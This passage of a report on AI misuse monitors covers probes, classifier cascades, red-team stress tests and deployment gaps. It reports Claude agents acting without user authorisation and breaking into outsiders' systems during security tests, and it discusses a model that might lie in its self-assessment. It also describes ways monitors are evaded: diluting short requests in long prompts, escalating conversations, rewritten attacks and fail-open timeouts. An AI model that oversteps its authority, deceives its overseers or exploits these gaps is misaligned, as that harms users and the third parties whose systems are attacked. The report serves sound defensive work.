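| Copy of the generator's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | Similar to a separate model costing 25% |

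Anthropic kept the generator's architecture confidential, so the costs of the first two probes and the retrained layer are illustrative.

The first two probes use the same amount of compute but performed very differently because of how they handle long prompts. The weaker probe averages over the whole prompt, so 20 dangerous words in a 1,000-word prompt get only 2% of the weight. The better probe scores each token, keeps a running average that gives half the weight to the newest score, and uses the highest value the average reaches. Three consecutive scores of 1 after a run of zeros raise this average to 0.875, however long the rest of the prompt is.

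The retrained layer is a compromise between a probe and a separate model. It is a copy of the generator's last layer, retrained to classify the prompt from the output of the layer before it. Retraining more layers, up to 16, gave no clear further improvement.

Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. The second-stage classifier was as large as the generator, so there was more compute to save than there would be with a small classifier. The tests also covered only prompts, so they provide little evidence about how well the cascades catch harmful answers to harmless questions.

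#### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on a different task, detecting high-stakes conversations, such as those about a medical emergency. Their probes read a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B and use about 16,000 operations per token. A separate model with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many.

At a false-flag rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model found 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false flags directly affect users. They suggest using a probe as a first stage with a false-flag rate of 20% to 40%, where its recall is much higher. By the cascade formula, though, escalating 30% of traffic can cut the cost of the second stage by at most a factor of 3.3. In their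 experiments, cascades typically matched a language model's performance at a half to a third of its cost.

Their cascade would need changes to detect rare violations. It escalates the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, because these are taken to be the most uncertain. That makes sense in their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes. If only one answer in 100,000 is a violation, an answer with a median score is almost certainly harmless, and the violations should be near the top of the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues instead escalate everything that scores above a threshold.

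### Why probes and text classifiers make different errors

In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its more compute-intensive second stage alone. They attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes. If the first stage lets through a harmless prompt that the second would have flagged, the cascade avoids a false flag.

The later Anthropic study measured this more directly on recorded attacks. Two separate classifiers of different sizes ranked the exchanges by suspiciousness fairly similarly, while the probe's ranking differed more from the small classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's also missed fewer attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. This fits Yang's finding that adding text-matching rules helped more than adding a second language-model judge.

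A likely reason is that a text classifier has to interpret the exchange from scratch, while a probe reads the generator's activations. The generator must have at least partly interpreted a coded request in order to answer it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, cites evidence that probes are a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher.

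Wording can mislead probes. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". It also gave lower scores to some serious requests phrased as jokes. A separate language model that reads the whole sentence may be less easily misled by one word.

The evidence for combining the two monitors has limits. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to test it, which tends to make results look better than they are, although equal weights did almost as well. The formula for joint misses also requires knowing how often both monitors miss the same violation, which a low correlation between their rankings doesn't show. The probe learned from labels produced by another Constitutional Classifier, so a gap in the constitution could affect both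 stages.

### What limits the use of probes

A probe needs the generator's activations, which are available to the model's developer and to a company that runs an open model on its own machines. A company that uses a model through another firm's online service usually receives only text, so it has to use a text classifier or rely on the provider's monitor.

The developer also has to train a new probe for each generator. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that probes could find a pattern of activations that signals harmful text in every model it examined, but the pattern was different in each one. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* have been tried on only one model. A text classifier can process the output of a new generator without retraining, though its recall may change.

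Once McKenzie and colleagues had stored the activations, training a probe took at most two hours on one chip. They found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting could noticeably improve a probe. The new probe then needs the same retesting that any monitor needs when the generator changes.

Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and text classifiers to refuse ordinary chatbot conversations at the same rate, 0.1%, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate on scientific requests. If 1% of queries were about chemistry or biology and all the flags fell on them, a system that flagged 0.05% of queries overall would flag 5% of those.

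Text classifiers can have the same problem when their rules are too broad. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its safeguards diverted almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic then rewrote the constitution behind its classifiers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology-related diversions by about 85% in testing. Diverting a question is also better for the user than refusing it, since a student who asks about cell division still gets an answer, though perhaps a weaker one.

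## Stress tests of safety classifiers

A stress test looks for a monitor's failures under attacks, unusual inputs, heavy load or strict time limits. The most commonly quoted result is the share of attacks the monitor missed. A developer can lower that share by letting the monitor flag more harmless text, take longer over each check or read more of the answer first. A live service can tolerate only a little of each, so a useful test sets the false-alarm rate, the checking time and the amount of text read to the values the service will use.

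### Testing under live limits

When Pal and colleagues were choosing a model to check traffic for Uber's assistants, the smallest candidate did better on a general set of attacks, letting through 11% compared with 15% for the model they eventually picked. But it also blocked 33% to 51% of legitimate requests, depending on the sample, while the model they picked blocked at most 1%.

A test that keeps the live limits in place has four steps:

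1. Draw a random sample of ordinary traffic and set the threshold so that the monitor flags no more than an allowed share of it, such as 0.05%.
2. Set the time limit and decide what the service will do when a check exceeds it.
3. Give the monitor text in the same pieces, and with the same earlier context, as it will get in live use.
4. Freeze these settings, run the violations and attacks, and count a miss whenever violating text reaches the user.

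Suppose a monitor eventually flags 190 of 200 violations, normally counted as 95% recall. If 6 of those flags arrive after the time limit in a service that fails open, and another 14 arrive after the user has seen the harmful part, the monitor has stopped only 170 violations, or 85%. In the earlier cost example, 15 violations a day would then reach users instead of 5.

Measuring a low false-flag rate takes a large sample of harmless answers. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 answers will produce about five flags, which is compatible with any true rate from about 0.016% to 0.12%. A sample of 100,000 narrows the range to between 0.037% and 0.066%.

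Cunningham and colleagues set Anthropic's classifiers to flag 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. Their systems refused a smaller share of live traffic, so a public sample is only a rough substitute for a service's own traffic.

They were less strict about timing. In one test, they used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards, cut to at most 20,000 tokens each. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point while the generator was writing, even on the last sentence. They acknowledge that the test may understate how many attacks work.

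### How many violations a test needs

A monitor that catches all 200 violations in a test could still have a miss rate of 1.5%, by the rule of three. If it misses 10 of the 200, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 2.4% to 9%. In the cost example, two to nine violations a day would reach users at those rates.

If the 200 violations are split equally among ten types of harm, a classifier that catches all 20 violations of one type could still have a miss rate of about 14% for that type.

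Comparing two monitors takes even more violations. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a recall of 95% from one of 97%, a developer needs about 1,500 violations for each monitor. Running both monitors on the same violations reduces the number needed, because only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

Natural violations are hard to collect in these quantities. At the base rate of 0.001% in the cost example, someone would have to read about 20 million answers to find 200 violations. So developers write violations themselves or have people and programs try to get the model to produce them. The recall they measure is for these violations rather than natural ones.

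A developer also learns little more from two hundred rewordings of ten requests than from the ten requests themselves. Pal and colleagues keep near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign together, either in the pool for improving the monitor or in the pool for testing it. Otherwise, a monitor could pass the test by recognising an attack that its developers had already addressed.

### Human testing of Constitutional Classifiers++

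Anthropic paid people to attack four successive versions of its classifiers, which the previous section compared. Testers were given access to a Claude model guarded by the classifiers and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

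Language models graded the answers. For each question, they first made a rubric by listing the key information in answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high on the rubric as the unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack whose answers passed on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval for the rate |
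|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. For the production system, the upper limit is the rate at which testers would find one vulnerability or none only 2.5% of the time. If λ is the expected number of vulnerabilities, that limit satisfies

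e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025

which gives λ = 5.57, or 0.028 per thousand over 198,000 attempts. That is higher than the 0.019 measured for the oldest system, so the counts alone don't establish that the production system is harder to break than any of the others.

Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest systems combined, and the newest, the production system, received 22% of the attempts. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, testers would have found one vulnerability or none in the production system about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the production system and the two-stage cascade gives 51%, so the apparent improvement between them could easily be luck.

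The evidence for the newer designs is stronger when their results are pooled. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If the underlying rates were the same, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer designs would appear by chance about 4.5% of the time.

#### Why the real uncertainty is larger

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, and they aren't. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, an average of one attempt every 32 seconds, so few of the attempts can have been new ideas. Sending 10,000 variations on a failed approach adds 10,000 attempts but very little evidence. Successes can also be related, since one good idea can lead to several similar vulnerabilities.

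The conditions also changed between campaigns. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with their rubrics. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Higher rewards and sample questions should make vulnerabilities easier to find, so comparing the counts may understate how well the later systems did. But nobody can separate that effect from the effects of the new questions and models.

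Even the number of attempts depends on a judgment about whose queries to count. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. That rule could also exclude a careful attacker who rarely set off the classifiers.

#### Attacks that worked on every question

Four attacks got past the oldest system on all eight questions. The testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours of work. One attack got past the exchange classifier on all eight, after 100 hours. No paid tester got past the two-stage cascade or the production system on all eight questions.

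However, experts outside the reward programme found universal attacks on the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paid testers had found none in 569,000 attempts. Their failure was evidence about attackers with similar skills, tools and incentives, but better-equipped attackers could do more.

### Google DeepMind's tests of probes

In January 2026, Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which tests probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because legitimate security work looks similar. The harmless test prompts include questions about how a well-known data breach happened and requests to check code for weaknesses.

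The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on much longer ones, some with about a million tokens. They also tested the probes on conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, and on harmful requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise them.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Escalating conversations missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
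|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe with a plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe with a weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.0% | 27.6% |
| Highest-token probe | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

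#### Why long inputs defeated the older probes

The first two probes in the table average over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short harmful request, as in Anthropic's earlier tests. Giving more weight to suspicious tokens isn't enough to prevent this. If one token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it has half the total weight in a prompt with 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only about 0.1% in a prompt with 900,000.

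The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time. If vⱼ is the harm score of token j and αⱼ is its weight, the score for the window ending at token t is

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

where both sums run over the ten tokens in the window. The probe's final score is the highest v̄ₜ anywhere in the prompt, so text outside that window can't dilute it.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, a false flag, which becomes more likely as a prompt gets longer, just as it does over repeated checks. If each position independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false spike, a harmless prompt with 900,000 positions would have a 59% chance of at least one. The highest-token probe, which takes maximums over single tokens, caught every long attack and so would rank first on misses alone, but it also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

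A weighted-average probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much.

#### Reading the results

These monitors did not all have the same false-flag rate. The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors on a separate set of prompts, counting a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They also published results with missed attacks given a fifth of that weight. With that weighting, the rolling-window design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%.

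Even at a rate of 0.2%, a service that receives 10 million prompts a day would wrongly flag about 20,000 of them. The rate on general traffic might be lower, because the ordinary test prompts were all about coding, which is closer to cyberattacks than most conversations are.

The test of long attacks was fairly small. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 231 attacks, of which the rolling-window probe missed 7 and the probe from the automated search missed 11. Seven misses in 231 are compatible with a miss rate of about 1% to 6%, so this test can't show which probe is better. The researchers estimated a 51% chance that the rolling-window design was better overall, after allowing for random variation in training.

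The difference between the old and new designs on long inputs is far too large to be due to chance, but the redesign didn't solve the other problems. The rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of the escalating conversations, perhaps partly because the training data contained only 41 such conversations. It also missed 42% of the newly rewritten attacks, compared with 2.4% of a large set of known jailbreaks.

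All these tests covered prompts, so they don't show whether a probe could stop a harmful answer partway through, or how much of it a user would see first.

#### Searching automatically for probes and attacks

The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed about half the test-error gap between the starting design and a perfect probe. The gains on the final tests were smaller than the search had suggested, partly because some of its progress came from lucky training runs. The search also used results on some long prompts to choose between designs, so its long-input figures are less independent than those for the other probes.

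They also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for a model that writes attacks, which raised the model's success rate on a single try from 20% to 26%. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and the generator's answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of the generator without safety training. The second condition matters because disguising a request can also make it harmless.

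Giving the attacking model feedback on its failures helped less than expected. Across 100 requests, each run 20 times, up to ten rounds of feedback did no better than the same number of fresh attempts. Fresh attempts are hard to beat because a request that gets through on 4 of 20 first attempts has an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts.

Early in this work, the search sometimes found prompts that crashed the server, and the scoring software counted the missing reply as a successful attack. The researchers changed it to count these cases as failed attacks. That was right for their purpose, but in a live service that fails open, a crashed monitor would let text through. A test for such a service should record crashes separately and check what the user receives.

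### Tests for real-time failures

A monitor that recognises harmful text can still fail in a streaming service because of where the software splits the answer, when the harmful part appears or how busy the machines are. There is much less published evidence on these failures than on jailbreaks.

#### Harm that spans chunks or appears late

A developer can test whether a monitor catches harm that spans two chunks by replaying the same violations with the chunk boundaries in different places. With 200-token chunks, moving the boundaries 25 tokens at a time gives eight versions of each answer. The words are the same in every version, so if the monitor catches six versions and misses two, the position of the boundaries caused the misses. The eight versions still count as one violation when calculating the sample size.

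The simplest way to test a monitor on harm that appears late in an answer is to group violations by where the harm begins and report recall for each group. The public set of 813 harmful answers has only about 73 in which the harm appears late, so a monitor that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of 4% on such answers. Google DeepMind's escalating conversations suggest that the true miss rate could be far higher, though they test harm that builds up over several prompts rather than within one answer.

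#### Load and slow checks

Uber's load test always left the chip with spare capacity, so it doesn't show what happens when demand exceeds capacity. A stress test should keep raising the load until checks miss their time limit, and measure how the service behaves and how quickly it recovers.

A stress test should also switch off some of the machines. Uber's system sends requests only to working machines in the same region, so when some fail, the others have more work. If three of ten machines fail when all are 60% busy, the other seven become 86% busy. By the simple queueing formula given earlier, a 20-millisecond check would then take an average of 140 milliseconds instead of 50.

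A check can be slow even when no requests are waiting in a queue. One version of the prompt filter described in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median delay of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, but its 99th percentile was 326 milliseconds, about eight times the median.

Measuring tail latency takes many requests. *Reflex-Guard* reports component timings from 100 requests for each classifier, so only about one request per classifier falls beyond the 99th percentile. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 such requests.

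Some published delay figures can't show rare, long delays. *SentGuard* simulates every check with the same delay, and *Predict, Don't React* bases its estimates on average speeds. These calculations are useful for choosing a design, but a developer still has to run the finished service under load to measure the long delays.

#### Timeouts and outages

To test timeouts, a developer can delay the monitor's replies, replace them with errors or switch the monitor off, and record what reaches the user. The correct result depends on the product. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, documents a guardrail connection that by default waits up to 5 seconds and rejects the request if the check fails. Customers can change the setting to let unchecked traffic through. Redpanda's Agentic Data Plane also rejects a request by default when it can't complete a check, whereas OpenAI's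 library lets the request through by default.

A time limit on checks doesn't solve the problem if an attacker can make them slow. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied monitors for AI agents and found that a hard limit either let unchecked actions through or denied service to legitimate users, depending on what the system did when a check timed out. There are few published measurements of this trade-off for chatbots.

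A developer should run these tests on the complete service, because sending text straight to the classifier would not reveal bugs in the surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and human testing that such bugs could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

### What each kind of test can show

A fixed test set is the best way to compare two monitors, because both face the same text and anyone can repeat the test. It also shows whether an update has broken something. Pal and colleagues use three sets: one of clear-cut examples, one of attacks and difficult cases, and one of samples from live traffic. A new policy must meet defined standards on all three before release. But a fixed set contains only attacks that somebody has thought of. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up fitting the monitor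 to those tests.

Paid human testing can find new kinds of attack, including ones that combine weaknesses in several parts of a service. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but the success rate is much harder to interpret because it depends on who took part, how much they were paid and how many similar attempts they made. Human testing also measures small improvements poorly, as the overlapping intervals for Anthropic's four systems show.

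Automated search can make far more attempts than manual testing and repeat them whenever the monitor changes. Pal and colleagues had several language models attack Uber's guardrail over multiple turns, giving them different amounts of information about how it worked. The guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable model even when that model had the full list of permitted requests, and at least 90% in the other conditions. Attackers who already knew there was a guardrail gained no further advantage from knowing which model it used.

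Those figures probably overstate how well the guardrail works. The attacking models also had safety training and refused to write 17% to 71% of first-turn attacks, but a determined attacker could use a model that doesn't refuse.

The methods work best together. People can look for new weaknesses, a program can generate variations on each one, and the developer can add some of the results to a fixed test set. The developer should keep the rest out of training, so that the next test doesn't only measure whether the classifier has memorized examples.

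### Grading the severity of a failure

Counting successful attacks gives a vague hint the same weight as a complete set of instructions. Anthropic's definition of a high-risk vulnerability is a simple way to separate them, but its cutoff excludes an attack that gets full answers to five of the eight questions and includes one that gets half the detail on six.

Some severity scales grade the text itself. Microsoft's content filter, for example, rates hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high. This helps a developer decide what to block, but it doesn't measure how easily someone else could repeat the failure. A medium-severity answer that anyone can get with a widely shared prompt may do more damage than a high-severity answer that took an expert a month to obtain.

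When it redeployed Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks related to cybersecurity, running from level 0 (informational) to level 4 (critical). It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
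- How easily could an attacker find it?

The scores add up to an initial level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is automatically level 0.

Anthropic intends each level of the scale to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, one level-4 jailbreak would outweigh 100 at level 1, so a monitor with fewer failures could be more dangerous. The factor and many of the scores are matters of judgment, and Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft.

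A failure's level can also change over time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. This would have been a severe failure before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would be level 0 now that every security scanner detects it.

Severity grading also helps when testing monitors that are deliberately overcautious. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless and low-risk requests to reduce the chance of letting a dangerous one through. If an attack gets past the classifier but obtains only harmless or low-risk material, a test without severity grading would still record a miss.

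## What deployed systems have shown

Monitors in live use encounter requests that no tester thought of. The most detailed recent account of what such a monitor found is about an after-the-fact check that Anthropic has run on its Claude models since June 2026.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that Anthropic calls self-assessment. Each time Claude finishes a response, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. The user never sees this step, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*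 (2026), a Chinese news report.

The assessment takes little extra computation because Claude reuses its stored computations on the conversation (the KV cache) and only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens. On live traffic, this added less than 2% to the computation, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网). Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7%, but its newer probe-based system adds about 1%.

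On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-flag rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not recall, which is the share of all real violations caught. If the stronger classifier catches 90% of real violations and self-assessment flags 78% of those, self-assessment catches about 70% of all violations, plus an unknown share of the 10% that the classifier missed. Its recall would then be between about 70% and 80%.

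Claude learned the task from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which read Anthropic's full safety rules and wrote example assessments. A second round of training rewarded Claude for using the right format, choosing the right category of harm and giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's. The researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and tested Claude on the missing category. Its recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. Conventional classifiers often do badly on kinds of harm missing from their training data.

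In a test of models of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-flag rate. A company that runs a small generator to save money would therefore gain little from having it check its own output.

#### What it found

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In one case it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. It also recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, did things its user hadn't authorised.

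A false-flag rate of 1% would be far too high for a blocking check. Every night, Anthropic instead groups the day's flags by customer and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags.

Grouping works because chance errors rarely accumulate on one account. If an account has 100 harmless conversations a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, it will collect five or more on about one day in 290. An account with 50 violations a day would collect about 39 flags at a recall of 78%. But some errors repeat. For example, a security company that asks about software flaws every day could be flagged every day. An administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction saying that the company has permission to test a particular system. Claude then passes work on that system but still flags attacks on others.

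#### Why it runs after the answer

Self-assessment starts only when the answer is complete, so it adds no delay but can't stop the first harmful answer from reaching the user. How much that matters depends on the harm. A scammer needs thousands of messages, so closing the account after the first day prevents most of the damage, but someone who wants a synthesis route may need only one answer.

Claude's self-assessment did poorly as a real-time block, which would require Anthropic to hold back each answer until Claude had assessed it. It lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers who are blocked know at once which request triggered the block and can reword it until it passes, but they don't get this feedback from a silent flag because they can't see it.

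#### Can a model judge itself?

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) objects that a model's review of its own conversation is less independent, because the jailbreak or invented persona that got the model to answer is still in the conversation. A smaller outside monitor understands less, but the jailbreak or persona has not already worked on it.

The published results only partly address this objection. Results on the held-out categories show that Claude can recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm, but not that it can still do so after a jailbreak has worked on it. The drop from 79% to 54% is also compatible with the objection, since attackers may have fooled both the generator and the assessor with the same words. But self-assessment caught live misuse that separate classifiers had missed, so it evidently isn't redundant, despite the loss of independence.

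Deliberate deception is a harder problem because a model that hid something in its answer could also lie in its assessment. Comparing the assessment with a stronger classifier's wouldn't necessarily expose this, and the assessor may miss the same problems as the model used to train it. Self-assessment is therefore much better evidence about what users are doing than about whether the model itself is behaving well.

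O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's justifications can't override. Yang's results with text-matching rules support that combination.

### Traffic the monitor never saw

All the detection figures so far cover only conversations that reached the monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, disclosed that a large amount of traffic had not reached it.

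Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, roughly 400,000 a day. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

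The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flag reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had screened the people with access, and Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors, for example in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

#### The later review

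Anthropic re-examined the raw transcripts, using Claude Sonnet 5 to search for harmful biological content in every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
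| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the review has weak points. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, finding no misuse in them doesn't rule out misuse in as many as 34 of the 378, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also thought an attacker could have got a job as a red-teamer, where their questions would look like everyone else's. The Next Web doesn't report the review's own recall. The review searched the messages people had sent, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question with a dangerous answer, such as the one about the garden pesticide.

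#### Recall and coverage

The classifiers' test results were no help here. If a monitor has recall r, and a share u of violations travels by a route the monitor doesn't cover, the share it flags is

(1 − u) × r

A monitor with 95% recall on the traffic it checks flags about 93% of all violations if 2% of them take a route it doesn't cover. The loss stays this small if violations are spread evenly over the traffic. But if attackers discover the route and half of all violations move there, the monitor flags 47.5%, while the recall measured in testing is still 95%.

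Unlike better classifiers, a simple routine might have helped. A developer can send a known test violation through every route each day and confirm that a flag arrives. They can also compare the number of answers with the number of verdicts. The first number must come from an independent source, such as billing records, because a setting like Anthropic's removes the log along with the check.

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, which was running without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access the same day.

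Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, which it published while the larger gap was still open. The company has since changed that report's rating of the risk from very low to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

#### Searches that miss things too

Reviews of old transcripts, like other forms of monitoring, can miss some of the material they are meant to cover. Anthropic (2026) reports that it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. It disclosed them on July 30. The AI agent that searched for the relevant transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

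In a letter about this search, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and kinds of test the reviewed runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The scope matters because a count of incidents means little without knowing what was searched.

#### Customers who keep their data

Some gaps in coverage result from customers' choices. Many businesses use Claude under zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. A blocking check can still work because it needs the text only for a moment, but finding a pattern across a day's requests is much harder without records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives the example of thieves who steal a company's login details and are difficult to detect unless somebody monitors the traffic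 for unusual behaviour.

Anthropic's system stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and announced it in September. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system, which looks for misuse spread over many requests, entered public beta on November 24. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. The arrangement eases the conflict between privacy and after-the-fact checks, but there are no published detection rates for it yet.

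### What a company can measure on live traffic

On the traffic its monitor covers, a company can measure precision far more easily than some other properties. Reviewers take a random sample of flags and count how many are correct. If 60 of 400 sampled flags are real violations, precision is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 19%. The company doesn't need to guess the base rate, because violations in live traffic already occur at their real rate. The result holds only for that traffic and that threshold, and it can change if the users change.

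Recall is much harder to measure because the misses are among the unflagged answers. In the earlier cost example, the monitor misses five violations a day in 10 million answers. Reviewers who read 100,000 unflagged answers would find an average of 0.05 violations. Cunningham and colleagues had this problem in their shadow deployment, where they could count flags but not misses.

One way to check a monitor's recall is to compare it with another monitor on the same traffic. If self-assessment finds violations that the classifiers missed, the classifiers' recall was below 100%. Anthropic has used such cases to improve the classifiers. But violations that both monitors miss remain undetected, so the comparison gives only an upper limit on recall.

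#### How far to trust the reports

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. The report states that these cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. They show that such misuse happens and that Anthropic sometimes catches it, but they can't be used to calculate a rate.

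Only one of those cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is weak evidence that the stricter safeguards on those models work. Fable 5 was released to the public only in June, so criminals had less than three of the nine months to use it, and Anthropic can report only the operations it noticed.

Admissions of failure deserve more trust than reports of success, since a company gains little by inventing them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic had disclosed, but only on the presumption that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal documents review part of the draft, and its review included the objection that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic called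 the model's criticisms fair and published them, but kept the incident redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports but hadn't done so by the time the August report came out.

### A cascade for live chat at DoorDash

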